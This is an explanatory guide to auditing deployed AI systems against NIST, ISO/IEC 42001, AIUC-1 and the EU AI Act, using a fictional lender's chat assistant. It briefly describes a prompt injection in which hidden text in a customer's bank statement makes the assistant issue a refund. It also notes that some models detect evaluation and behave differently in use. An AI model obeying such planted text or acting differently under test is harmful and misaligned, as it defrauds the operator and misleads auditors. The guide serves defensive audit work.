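# Auditing deployed AI systems against risk frameworks and governance standards

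## What an audit of a deployed AI system is

In an audit of a deployed AI system, an auditor compares evidence about the system and the organisation that runs it with a fixed set of requirements, and reports where the evidence meets those requirements and where it does not. The requirements can come from a law, a published standard, a risk framework or the organisation's own policy. "Deployed" means that real users are already using the system, at least in part.

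*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) dates AI auditing as a research field to a 2014 article by Sandvig and colleagues. It singles out three older lines of work that AI auditing can draw on: IT audits of how companies develop software, computer scientists' testing of models, and the certification of consumer goods before sale. Each has its own vocabulary, so an accountant, a software tester and a certification body can use the same word for different things.

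### The lender's assistant

As a fictional example, a consumer lender runs a customer service chat assistant on its website. Customers ask it about fees and repayment dates and upload documents such as payslips, bank statements and letters from an employer. The assistant reads their messages and documents and looks up the lender's fee rules. It can refund a fee of up to 50 euros on its own, but larger refunds go to a member of staff. It does not decide who gets a loan.

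The lender rents the underlying language model from another company, the model supplier, rather than training its own. Each conversation goes to the supplier's servers, which return text. The lender's engineers wrote standing instructions for the model, connected the document reader and the refund tool, and added a filter that screens replies. The AI system includes the model, these additions, and the staff who take over difficult cases. Because the lender developed the assistant and uses it in its work, it is both the system's provider (the organisation that develops a system and supplies it under its own name) and its deployer (the organisation that uses it).

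The assistant handles 200,000 conversations a month, so a fault that occurs once in a thousand conversations occurs 200 times a month.

### The model, the system and the organisation

An auditor can examine any of three objects here, and a good result for one is little evidence about the others. Mökander and colleagues proposed a separate audit for each, with model audits before release, application audits of the products that companies build on the model, and governance audits of the company that develops it. Governance audits could also be applied to the lender, which chose the model, wrote the instructions and bears the consequences of mistakes. Such an audit would examine the lender's management system. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), defines a management system as the connected parts of an organisation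 that set its policies and objectives, and the processes for reaching them. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers management systems for AI.

Suppose the supplier's tests are sound, the model does well on them, and the lender then connects it to files that customers upload. One customer uploads a bank statement with an instruction in white type to refund the latest fee, and the assistant refunds it. This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text in the system's input as an instruction, against the operator's intent. The model hasn't changed since it passed the supplier's tests, but the system has failed because the lender allowed text in a customer's file to trigger a refund.

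An AI system can also pass even if its model would fail when tested alone. A model that occasionally proposes a 500-euro refund would fail that test, but the assistant passes if the payment software rejects any refund above 50 euros.

The organisation can fail while the system behaves well. Perhaps nobody at the lender is responsible for reading complaints about the assistant, nobody recorded who raised the refund limit from 30 euros to 50, and the supplier's notices about new model versions go to an employee who left in the spring. The assistant still works today because of luck or one diligent engineer. The system can also fail when the policies, minutes and risk register are all in order, for example if the assistant quotes last year's late fee.

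Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call the underlying mistake an "abstraction error": judging a part, such as a single component, as if that were enough to judge the whole. They write about companies that develop the most capable models, not firms that only deploy them, but the same mistake can occur in the lender's case. They also hold that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has audited the model it builds on. Taken strictly, this means the lender cannot secure full credibility on its own, because it cannot inspect the supplier's model. Its auditor can still test what the assistant does, and should state which facts about the model she took on trust.

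Some people conclude the opposite, that only applications should be audited, because harm depends so much on context. Mökander and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. Some problems, such as where the training data came from, are easier to deal with upstream. The levels also depend on each other. Continuous monitoring of an application requires a monitoring plan, and a governance audit is needed to verify that the plan exists.

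### Criteria, evidence, controls and findings

Criteria are the requirements against which an auditor judges the evidence. In ISO's usage, evidence is any verifiable record, statement of fact or other information relevant to the criteria. A control is a measure meant to reduce a risk, such as an approval step or a permission limit. A finding is the result of comparing evidence with a criterion. It is either conformity, if the requirement is met, or nonconformity, if it is not. The auditor reaches a conclusion after weighing all the findings against the purpose of the audit.

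For the lender, one criterion might be that the assistant refunds no more than 50 euros without staff approval. The control is a cap in the payment software. The evidence could include the cap's settings, a month of payment records, and a test in which the auditor requests a 60-euro refund.

Suppose the records show a customer who received 40 euros twice in one conversation. The assistant conforms if the limit applies to each refund, but this is a nonconformity if the limit applies to each conversation. The auditor cannot settle which reading is right by testing more, because the evidence is the same under both. This is a good reason to set the requirements before the audit, as *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint vocabulary standard from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, requires.

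An auditor who checks only fixed criteria can miss a danger that nobody put on the list. Mökander and colleagues therefore distinguish compliance audits, which compare a system with predefined standards, from risk audits, in which auditors ask open-ended questions about how the system works and what could go wrong. They argue that compliance audits alone are unlikely to give adequate assurance for large language models, partly because standards had yet to emerge in 2023 and partly because one model can serve so many purposes. The second reason is weaker once a company has given the model one narrow job, and they do assign compliance audits to the application level. Even at that level, though, the lender's criterion about 50 euros would not have led an auditor to look for white type in a bank statement.

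### Audit, assessment, assurance, certification, monitoring

"Assessment" is the broadest of these terms. It covers any structured judgement of a system, whether or not the criteria are fixed or the assessor is independent, so an open-ended search for risks counts as an assessment even when it doesn't qualify as an audit. Brundage and colleagues likewise treat audits as one kind of assessment. Sources differ more on the narrower terms. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for UK public bodies, uses "testing" for the whole system and "evaluation" for the model inside it, whereas Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for models, systems and organisations.

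The term "assurance" comes from accountancy. According to *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2014), an Australian standard, a practitioner in an assurance engagement gathers enough evidence to express a conclusion that raises the confidence of people other than the responsible party. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) uses the term more broadly to cover measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, with audits as one technique among several. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) similarly describes auditing as one possible specialism within a wider assurance profession.

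Researchers disagree about how audit differs from assurance. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) write that audits look at outcomes, mostly happen after deployment, and tend to be punitive, while assurance also examines the processes behind the outcomes, continues throughout the system's life, and aims at improvement. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for both. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) combines the two terms to name a method modelled on financial audits and already used under New York City's bias audit law.

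Kim and colleagues' distinction would exclude ISO's audits of management systems, which largely examine processes and many of which are meant to help the organisation improve. Here "audit" keeps the broader sense of a systematic comparison of evidence with stated criteria, ending in findings and a conclusion, whether the evidence concerns processes or outcomes. "Assurance" means the justified confidence that the result gives to someone who relies on it. The level of confidence depends on the access and testing behind the result.

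Certification may follow an audit. ISO/IEC defines it as a third party's statement that an object meets specified requirements, and uses the term "declaration" when an organisation makes the same statement about itself. A certificate applies only to the object it names, so one for the lender's management system does not cover what the assistant told a particular customer. ISO/IEC's vocabulary also notes that such a statement is not in itself a legal guarantee. Conformity assessment is the broader term for demonstrating that specified requirements are met, and it includes testing, inspection and certification. Under the EU AI Act, the term refers more narrowly to the procedure that a high-risk system must go through before it reaches the market.

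Monitoring is measurement of a system in operation. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sort it into six kinds:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and of good quality
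- security against attacks and misuse
- compliance with rules
- large-scale effects on people

Their definition of monitoring is broad enough to include much of an auditor's fieldwork. In practice, monitoring differs from an audit in that it doesn't require a verdict. A dashboard that counts the lender's daily refunds is monitoring, and the count becomes audit evidence when an auditor compares it with a requirement.

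### Who does the auditing

Standards bodies classify audits by the auditor's relation to what is being audited. In a first-party or internal audit, the organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, the auditor is a customer or someone else with a user's interest, as when the lender audits its model supplier. A third-party auditor is independent of the provider and has no such interest. Under ISO/IEC's rule, the lender's internal audit is still first-party if an outside consultant performs it on the lender's behalf and under its control.

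Sources differ on what counts as a third-party audit. ISO/IEC's vocabulary lists consumer-protection regulators among second parties, because they represent users, while ISO's auditing guidelines place regulatory audits under third parties. Kim and colleagues call an assessment third-party if the people doing it are outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this would include a colleague from another department. A buyer told that a product has had a "third-party audit" should ask which definition the seller is using.

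Mökander and colleagues point out that internal auditors have the access but may collude with the people they examine, and that managers can ignore unwelcome advice when no outsider is watching. External auditors are more credible but often see less. Mökander and colleagues recommend external audits with the provider's active cooperation, which is sensible, though the lender can promise cooperation only for its own half of the system.

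### Why a test before release does not settle the matter

An audit can add to the testing the lender did before launch, partly because a language model typically gives varying outputs for the same input. If the assistant wrongly grants a certain refund once in fifty independent attempts, a tester who tries once will most likely see a refusal, but a customer who asks twenty times has about a one in three chance of getting the money.

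Customers also do things that testers did not think of, such as photographing crumpled letters, switching languages halfway through, or pasting in an entire quarrel with a previous agent. Rao and colleagues stress that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce this variety. They also stress that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, and so may behave differently in use. Their report draws on 87 papers and three workshops, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. This is good evidence of a gap between test and use, but the report does not give the rate at which tested systems go wrong, so the lender cannot use it to estimate its own risk.

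The system can change after launch. The supplier can replace a rented model with a new version, the lender's engineers can edit its instructions, and customers can start bringing different problems. The model itself does not learn from those customers because, as Mökander and colleagues note, it only processes new input after its developer has finalised it. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour that makes earlier test results less applicable. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. The UK testing framework calls for retesting whenever the data, the model release or the surrounding pipeline changes. A one-time audit has the same weakness as the launch test, so Mökander and colleagues want some continuous auditing after deployment.

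### The order of the work

ISO's guidelines lay out a sequence for audits of management systems that also suits an audit of the assistant itself:

1. Set the objectives, scope and criteria: which parts of the assistant, against which requirements, over what period.
2. Contact the lender and establish whether the audit is feasible, including whether the auditor will get the access she needs.
3. Read the documents, plan the work and divide it among the team.
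4. Collect and verify evidence through interviews, records and tests.
5. Compare the evidence with the criteria, draw the conclusion, and discuss both with the lender at a closing meeting.
6. Write and distribute the report.
7. Check later whether the lender has corrected what failed.

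## Choosing a framework or standard to audit against

An auditor needs criteria before she can begin, and the lender can draw on existing ones. Several organisations publish voluntary documents on running AI systems responsibly, but these differ greatly in how an auditor can use them. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes outcomes an organisation should aim for. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system. The AI Controls Matrix is a catalogue of security measures. AIUC-1 is a scheme for certifying AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions, such as the lender's assistant, which can refund fees.

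| Document | Issuer | What it covers | What can fail | What a pass tells a reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | A US government agency | How an organisation handles AI risk, from policy to daily operation | Nothing, until someone turns the outcomes into criteria | There is no official pass. A claim to "follow NIST" is only as strong as the criteria behind it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Two international standards bodies | Policies, roles and processes for AI | The organisation's management system | A certification body found that the management system met the standard, for the systems named on the certificate |
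| AI Controls Matrix | The Cloud Security Alliance, a US non-profit | Security and governance of cloud-based AI | Individual controls | The controls that someone assessed were in place |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, a small company | One AI agent and the controls around it | The agent or its controls | The agent got through adversarial tests and an audit, in the version that the testers saw |

A lender with no process for catching its assistant's wrong answers would have a nonconformity with ISO/IEC 42001, but a wrong answer alone is not a nonconformity.

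### The NIST framework

NIST released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023, after several public drafts and workshops. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency's page about the document, use is voluntary. The framework applies to any sector and any use of AI, so it contains nothing specific about lenders or refunds. Its first part describes seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. Such a system does its job reliably, is safe, withstands attacks and faults, protects privacy and keeps harmful bias in check. The people behind it are open about it and answer for it, and users can understand why it produced a given output. The part that auditors use is the "Core", which NIST divides into four functions and then into numbered subcategories:

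- Govern covers the organisation as a whole. Under Govern 2.1, staff know who is responsible for AI risks and whom to tell about them. The lender falls short here if nobody has the job of reading complaints about the assistant.
- Map is the work of establishing what a system is for and what could go wrong. Map 2.2 asks for documentation of what the system does not know and how people oversee its output.
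- Measure is testing and monitoring. Measure 2.4 asks the organisation to monitor the behaviour of the system and its components in production.
- Manage is deciding what to do about the risks. Manage 1.3 asks for a planned and documented response to each high-priority risk.

Manage 1.3 also shows why a system cannot fail the framework as NIST wrote it. The subcategory lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting a risk as possible responses. For the bank statement with a hidden instruction to refund a fee, the lender could stop uploaded text from triggering refunds, insure itself against the loss, remove the refund tool, or accept the risk. If one conversation in 10,000 ended in a fraudulent 50-euro refund, the lender would lose 1,000 euros a month and might reasonably accept that. Any of the four responses fits Manage 1.3 if the lender plans and documents it.

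Measure 2.6 is the closest the NIST framework comes to setting a limit. Under it, a system's remaining risk must stay within the organisation's risk tolerance, but the organisation sets that tolerance itself. This flexibility lets the framework suit a hospital, a bank and a two-person start-up alike, but it also means that two audits against the framework may have very little in common.

NIST also publishes profiles, which adapt the framework to a technology or a sector. The Generative AI Profile, published on July 26, 2024, is the relevant one for the lender because the assistant generates text. It is meant to help organisations identify risks unique to generative AI, and it suggests actions to address them. The lender still has to choose among these suggestions and decide what counts as carrying one out. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure.

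### A revision under a new name

Version 1.0 is still the latest finished version, but on December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of its successor, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", for public comment. The graphic with the announcement still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, so the four functions seem likely to remain.

Some subcategories of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework may be changed or removed. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as NIST notes on its page about version 1.0. Govern 3.1 and Map 1.2 seem most likely to be affected because they mention demographic diversity, as does Measure 2.12 because it concerns the environmental impact of AI models. A lender that cares about one of these subcategories can write it into its own policy, and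 the auditor can then audit against that policy whatever NIST decides.

"SI" stands for "super intelligence". On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence". The order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts old rules, contracts and grants, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). SI means whatever US law already defines as AI, although the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. The term is confusing because AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, while in a new NIST document it can include a chat assistant that refunds late fees.

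Auditors will see both names for some time. In November, NIST published a report on a workshop held in May, before the order, under the title *NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that other federal agencies were still writing "AI" in December. Publications from before the order, including version 1.0 and the Generative AI Profile, keep their names.

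An auditor should therefore search under both terms and cite each document by full title, version and date. Contracts should cite documents the same way. Suppose the lender's contract with its model supplier requires the supplier to follow "the current NIST AI Risk Management Framework". Once version 2.0 is final, the supplier could argue that the clause means version 1.0, since no later document has that name.

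### Turning an outcome into a criterion

Govern 1.6 is a useful subcategory to work through because nobody can audit a system they don't know about. NIST calls for "Mechanisms" to be "in place to inventory AI systems", and for the organisation to resource them in line with its risk priorities. This is too vague for an auditor to test as written. A spreadsheet last opened in 2024 is arguably a mechanism, and it is unclear whether "AI systems" includes a transcription feature in phone software or how much staff time would be enough.

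The auditor and the lender have to settle these points before fieldwork starts. Their criterion might read:

> On the audit date, the lender has one register of every AI system it uses, including rented systems and AI features inside other software. Each entry lists the system's owner, purpose, model version and risk level, the data and tools it can reach, and the limits on its actions. Staff add a system before its first use and update its entry within ten working days of a change. A named employee has paid time to maintain the register and checks every high-risk entry once a quarter.

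The lender chose the ten-day deadline and the quarterly check; NIST doesn't prescribe either. A company that changes its systems every day would need a shorter deadline.

The auditor requests the register with its edit history, the instruction that tells staff to add new systems, records of the quarterly checks, and proof that the named employee has time for the work. This evidence shows her which systems the lender believes it has. To find systems missing from the register, she needs records kept for other purposes, such as supplier invoices, the list of applications that staff sign in to, and logs of network traffic to companies that sell AI models. She compares register entries with the live systems. That check cannot reveal omissions, so she also looks in the register for the AI products on the invoices.

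Sampling works badly for this second check. Suppose the lender has 60 software suppliers, and three of them sell it AI features that are missing from the register. A random sample of ten would include at least one of the three only about 43% of the time. Checking all 60 is tedious but probably the better use of a day.

The auditor and the lender should also agree beforehand on what counts as failure. In this audit, one system missing from the register is a nonconformity, and so is an entry that has been wrong for more than ten working days. Suppose the register lists the assistant and a fraud-detection model, but an invoice shows that the complaints team also pays for a tool that summarises recorded calls. The lender fails because that tool is missing, and also because the assistant's entry still gives the refund limit as 30 euros, months after someone raised it to 50.

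If the auditor had found no such gaps, she could report that the lender conformed to a criterion derived from Govern 1.6. She should not write that the lender "complies with NIST", because another company could derive a criterion that is much easier to meet from the same sentence. For the same reason, the employee who maintains the register should not make the final decision on the criterion, and the auditor should object if someone drafts a criterion that leaves out rented systems without mentioning it.

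### Documents that come with their own requirements

ISO/IEC 42001 gives the auditor a ready-made set of requirements. ISO and IEC publish the standard, and separate certification bodies award the certificates. Manimbo and Sigman (2026), in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, explain what a certificate covers. They work for Schellman, a certification body with a commercial interest in the standard, but their account is a useful warning to buyers. A certificate's scope states the organisation's role, the function that the AI supports and the names of the systems included. The lender could hold a valid certificate that covers its fraud-detection model but not the assistant. The organisation also selects which of the standard's controls apply to it and justifies the selection in a "statement of applicability". Two certified companies may therefore have different controls, so a careful buyer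 asks for this statement as well as the certificate.

The AI Controls Matrix goes into more detail on security. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) has 243 control objectives in 18 domains and builds on the Alliance's older matrix for cloud computing. Version 1.1 followed in June 2026 with 247 objectives, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). The domains range from familiar subjects, such as access management, to the security of the model.

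The Alliance publishes auditing guidance as well as the controls, so an auditor can skip much of the drafting that Govern 1.6 required. Its *AICM Implementation & Auditing Guidelines* (2025) cover the 243 controls in the first version, so an auditor using version 1.1 should check that the guidance matches. The lender would not need every control. The matrix itself has no overall pass, so for an overall result the lender would have to enter the Alliance's assurance programme, STAR for AI. According to Manimbo and Sigman, a company can reach Level 2 by combining ISO/IEC 42001 certification with the Alliance's own AI questionnaire and scoring.

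Even with a catalogue this long, the auditor has to consider the assistant's risks before she picks controls. Otherwise she can tick off dozens of sound controls on passwords, backups and cloud settings while hidden text in a bank statement can still manipulate the assistant.

AIUC-1 comes closest to testing the assistant itself. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consulting-service listing, the scheme has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. They cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. The testing-tool page *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?* gives requirement D003 as "Restrict unsafe tool calls". For the lender, the obvious example is a refund triggered by a customer's document.

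According to the auditing firm Sensiba, certification begins with testers attacking the agent, for instance with prompt injection and attempts to make it leak data or misuse its tools. The company seeking certification fixes the problems they find. Auditors then compare all the evidence with the requirements and send their report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. The scheme also includes an audit of operational controls, which examines policies and processes. BSI offers this audit under the name *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

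A reader would learn more about the assistant from an AIUC-1 certificate than from an ISO/IEC 42001 one, but there are reasons for caution. AIUC both owns the standard and issues the certificates, whereas ISO leaves certification to others. The software-architecture site arc42 warns in *AIUC-1* that the scheme is the commercial initiative of a single small company. Half the controls are optional, so a buyer should ask which of those the auditors checked. The findings could also go out of date between checks. Auditors review operational controls once a year, and technical testing takes place at least once a quarter, but the assistant handles about 600,000 conversations a quarter and its supplier could replace the model at any time.

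### What a crosswalk saves

An organisation that uses more than one of these documents will find that they overlap. A crosswalk is a table that pairs the items of one document with those of another, so that an auditor can collect evidence once and use it twice. NIST publishes one between its framework and ISO/IEC 42001. How much work it saves varies from item to item:

| NIST subcategory | Items that NIST pairs with it | Can the same evidence serve for both? |
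|---|---|---|
| Govern 2.2: staff and partners receive training in AI risk management | Competence | Largely. Training records are relevant to both, though NIST's item also includes partners |
| Measure 2.4: monitoring in production | Monitoring and measurement; operation and monitoring; event logs | Largely. The assistant's logs and the reviews of them are relevant to both |
| Govern 1.6: an inventory of AI systems | Documentation of data, tools, computing power and staff | Only in part |
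| Govern 1.7: retiring AI systems safely | Operation and monitoring | Only in part. Good monitoring does not show that the lender deletes old data or cancels access keys |
| Measure 2.7: evaluating security and resilience | Seven items, including roles, design documents and impact assessment | Only in part. The lender could produce all seven documents without anyone having attacked the assistant |

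Govern 1.6 is the clearest mismatch. The paired ISO items concern the resources behind AI systems, such as their data and the people who run them. The lender could have an excellent file on the assistant, listing its document reader, refund tool, servers and engineers, and still overlook the tool that summarises complaint calls. Conversely, a complete register may record each system in one line and fall well short of what ISO expects on resources.

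NIST's table does not grade its matches, so a close one looks the same as a loose one. Some other crosswalks do grade them. Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, compared the NIST framework's 72 subcategories with his own set of controls for organisations adopting AI, and counted 47 as met directly and 25 only in part. He was judging his own controls and drafted the comparison with AI assistance, but the counts give some idea of how common partial matches can be. If the lender treated all 72 as equivalent, it would overstate its position on about a third of them.

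The NIST crosswalk also needs checking against ISO/IEC 42001 itself, because NIST made it from the final draft, not the published edition, and it contains small mistakes. Item B.2.2 appears as "AI policy" in most places but as "Customers" in one, and Govern 5.2 appears twice with different matches. A crosswalk helps an auditor find where evidence might be, but she still has to read both requirements before she reuses any. If version 2.0 of the NIST framework renumbers the subcategories, it may need a new crosswalk.

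### Choosing by purpose

For internal improvement, the NIST framework is usually the best place to start. It is free, covers the whole organisation, and doesn't require anyone to pass an assessment. The lender could pick ten subcategories that match its real worries, write a criterion for each as it did for Govern 1.6, and add more the following year. The main danger is that managers will choose criteria they already meet, so someone outside the assistant's team should help pick them.

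When the pressure for an audit comes from a customer, the lender should choose the standard that best addresses the customer's question. A business partner who worries that the assistant could leak payslips will learn little from a certificate for the lender's management system. Results from AIUC-1 testing, or from an audit of selected controls in the matrix, would address that worry more directly. The lender is more likely to ask such questions than to receive them, because it rents its model from another company. It should ask the supplier for the scope of any certificate and check that the scope names the service the lender rents.

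If a tender or an investor requires a certificate, the lender needs ISO/IEC 42001 if the certificate must cover the organisation, or AIUC-1 if it must cover the assistant. Companies that already have a certified information security management system have less work to do for ISO/IEC 42001. Manimbo and Sigman report that such companies can often adapt their existing risk process, internal audits and management reviews instead of building new ones.

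These documents are least promising as a legal defence, since none of them is a law. The law firm Crowell writes in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that another voluntary NIST document, the draft Cyber AI Profile, could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs. The same could happen to the risk management framework, though Crowell's view is a prediction about a draft, not a court ruling. If a customer sued over a wrongly charged fee, the lender could at least show that it had followed a recognised method.

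An audit can also hurt the lender in court. If a report lists a missing register entry and nobody adds it for a year, that is evidence that the lender knew about the problem and did nothing. A lender that wants legal protection should therefore first find out which laws apply to the assistant, take its audit criteria from them, and use the voluntary documents for details the laws leave open.

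## Finding out which laws require an assessment

Whether a law requires the lender to assess its assistant depends on where people use the assistant, the lender's role, the assistant's purpose and when the duty starts. The lender should record these four facts for every system in its register before anyone drafts audit criteria, since a change in one of them can create or remove a duty. Few laws require an independent audit of a deployed system. More often, a company has to do its own assessment, keep records and show them to an authority on request.

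The EU AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed of these laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026 and postponed many of its duties, so older checklists often give the wrong dates. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a law firm's unofficial copy of the Act with the changes marked in colour. Deleted wording remains in red, so an auditor who copies a passage into a criterion should check it against the official text.

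### Place, role, purpose and date

The Act applies to providers that supply an AI system in the EU, wherever they are based, and to deployers located there. It also applies to providers and deployers elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU, so a lender in Toronto whose assistant answers customers in Spain has to comply.

The lender is both a provider and a deployer under the Act, even though it rents the model and is the assistant's only user. A company that buys a finished system starts out as a deployer, but it becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, an employer takes on a provider's duties if it starts using a general chat tool to rank job applicants.

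Purpose decides how heavy the duties are. The Act bans some uses outright, such as inferring employees' emotions at work other than for medical or safety reasons. It then defines two groups of high-risk systems:

- **Systems in regulated products.** The AI is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, and product law requires a third-party conformity assessment.
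- **Stand-alone systems.** The AI has a purpose on the list in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

The provider's instructions, technical documents and sales materials all count as evidence of the purpose, so an auditor should read the marketing pages too.

A system on the Annex III list is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment. The provider must document this reasoning before launch and register the system. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their finances or performance at work.

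The amended Act has these starting dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most bans, and the duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of generated content, for systems launched before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems |
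| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for systems in regulated products |

The delay covers the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of the companies involved. The articles on conformity assessment, monitoring and incident reports are not formally postponed, but they have little effect until the classification rules apply.

Systems already in use on the starting date get a grace period until their design changes significantly. The grace period covers every copy of the same type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sold one copy of a CV-screening tool before 2 December 2027 could keep selling the unchanged tool without a conformity assessment. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

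An auditor who accepts this grace period as a reason for not applying the high-risk rules needs proof of the launch date and a full change log. A company whose system is built on a rented model would be unwise to plan on years of exemption, because a new version of the model might count as a significant change in design and end the grace period.

### Three cases

The lender's assistant, as described so far, is not high-risk, because customer service of this kind is not on the Annex III list. The lender therefore needs no conformity assessment for it. It still has some lighter duties:

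- It must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though since the 2026 amendment it need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.
- It must design the assistant so that customers learn by their first interaction that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.
- On a plain reading of the Act, it must also mark the assistant's replies as artificially generated in a machine-readable form, as far as this is technically feasible.

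The auditor can test the second duty in a minute by opening the chat as a new customer.

This classification holds only while people use the assistant as described. It already reads payslips and bank statements, and a loan officer might ask it whether an applicant earns enough. The auditor should therefore check how both staff and customers use the assistant.

If the lender lets the assistant score creditworthiness, the assistant becomes high-risk, because Annex III lists systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals. The list makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so it does not cover the lender's separate fraud-detection model. The assistant would still be high-risk if a loan officer made the final decision, because scoring a person's finances is profiling, which rules out an exemption.

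The lender could also argue that a small consumer loan is not an "essential" service, the term used in the heading above this entry in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), issued in May, propose an interpretation of that word. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, the draft counts bank accounts and mortgages as essential but not stock trading or premium credit cards. A small consumer loan lies in between. Relying on this gap would be a considerable risk, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

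In the third case, an employer buys a CV-screening tool that filters applications and ranks candidates. The vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The tool is high-risk because Annex III names both filtering applications and evaluating candidates. It is a weak defence that a recruiter makes the final choice, as vendors often stress, because under the draft guidelines a tool that materially influences a decision may be high-risk even when a human makes it (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). A tool that only converts CVs into a uniform layout has a better claim to be performing a narrow procedural task.

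### Who performs the conformity assessment

In the conformity assessment, the provider must show that its high-risk system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, instructions for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider does this assessment itself for every Annex III area except biometrics, so the lender would assess its own scoring assistant and the vendor would assess its own CV tool.

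In a self-assessment, the provider checks that its quality management system (its documented policies and procedures for complying with the Act) contains everything the Act requires. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements. It also verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system in use match that documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and, for most Annex III systems, registers the system in an EU database. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is an unplanned change that affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose.

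For biometric systems, a provider can choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied the relevant official standards or specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments. Notified bodies can examine the training and test data, run their own tests and, as a last resort, access the trained model. Their certificates for Annex III systems last at most four years.

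AI in a regulated product follows the assessment procedure in the law covering that product. The procedure may involve an outside body, but the 2026 amendment clarifies that adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself require the manufacturer to use one.

The CE marking on a CV tool does not show that anyone outside the vendor has examined it. The vendor does take legal responsibility for the declaration it signs, and an authority can later demand the documentation, the data sets and, in some circumstances, the source code. But an employer who wants independent evidence will usually have to ask for a voluntary audit.

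### Whether ISO/IEC 42001 certification is enough

Providers can show compliance more easily by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a high-risk system conforms to such a standard, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity applies only once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal.

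The standards are late. The European Union listed this delay and slow progress in setting up national authorities among its reasons for moving the high-risk dates in the 2026 amendment. If standards remain unavailable, the Commission can, under certain conditions, adopt "common specifications" that create the same presumption.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption by itself. International standards have no special status under the Act unless they become harmonised standards and the Official Journal lists them for this purpose. The certificate also covers the provider's management system, while much of what the provider has to prove concerns a particular AI system, such as its accuracy and resistance to attack.

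The certificate can still save the lender some work. A provider that has not applied harmonised standards must describe in its technical documentation how it meets the requirements and list any other standards it used. The lender could list ISO/IEC 42001, and records from the certification audit may help show that it has the required procedures. The auditor should check each record against the Act, much as she would check a crosswalk. If a supplier claims its certificate makes it "AI Act compliant", she should ask for the Official Journal reference and the list of requirements the standard covers.

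### Duties while the system is in use

Deployers of high-risk systems do not repeat the provider's conformity assessment, but they have duties of their own. For the CV tool, the employer must:

- follow the vendor's instructions for use
- give the job of overseeing the tool to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative enough for the tool's purpose
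- monitor the tool, and suspend its use and inform the vendor and the authority if it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
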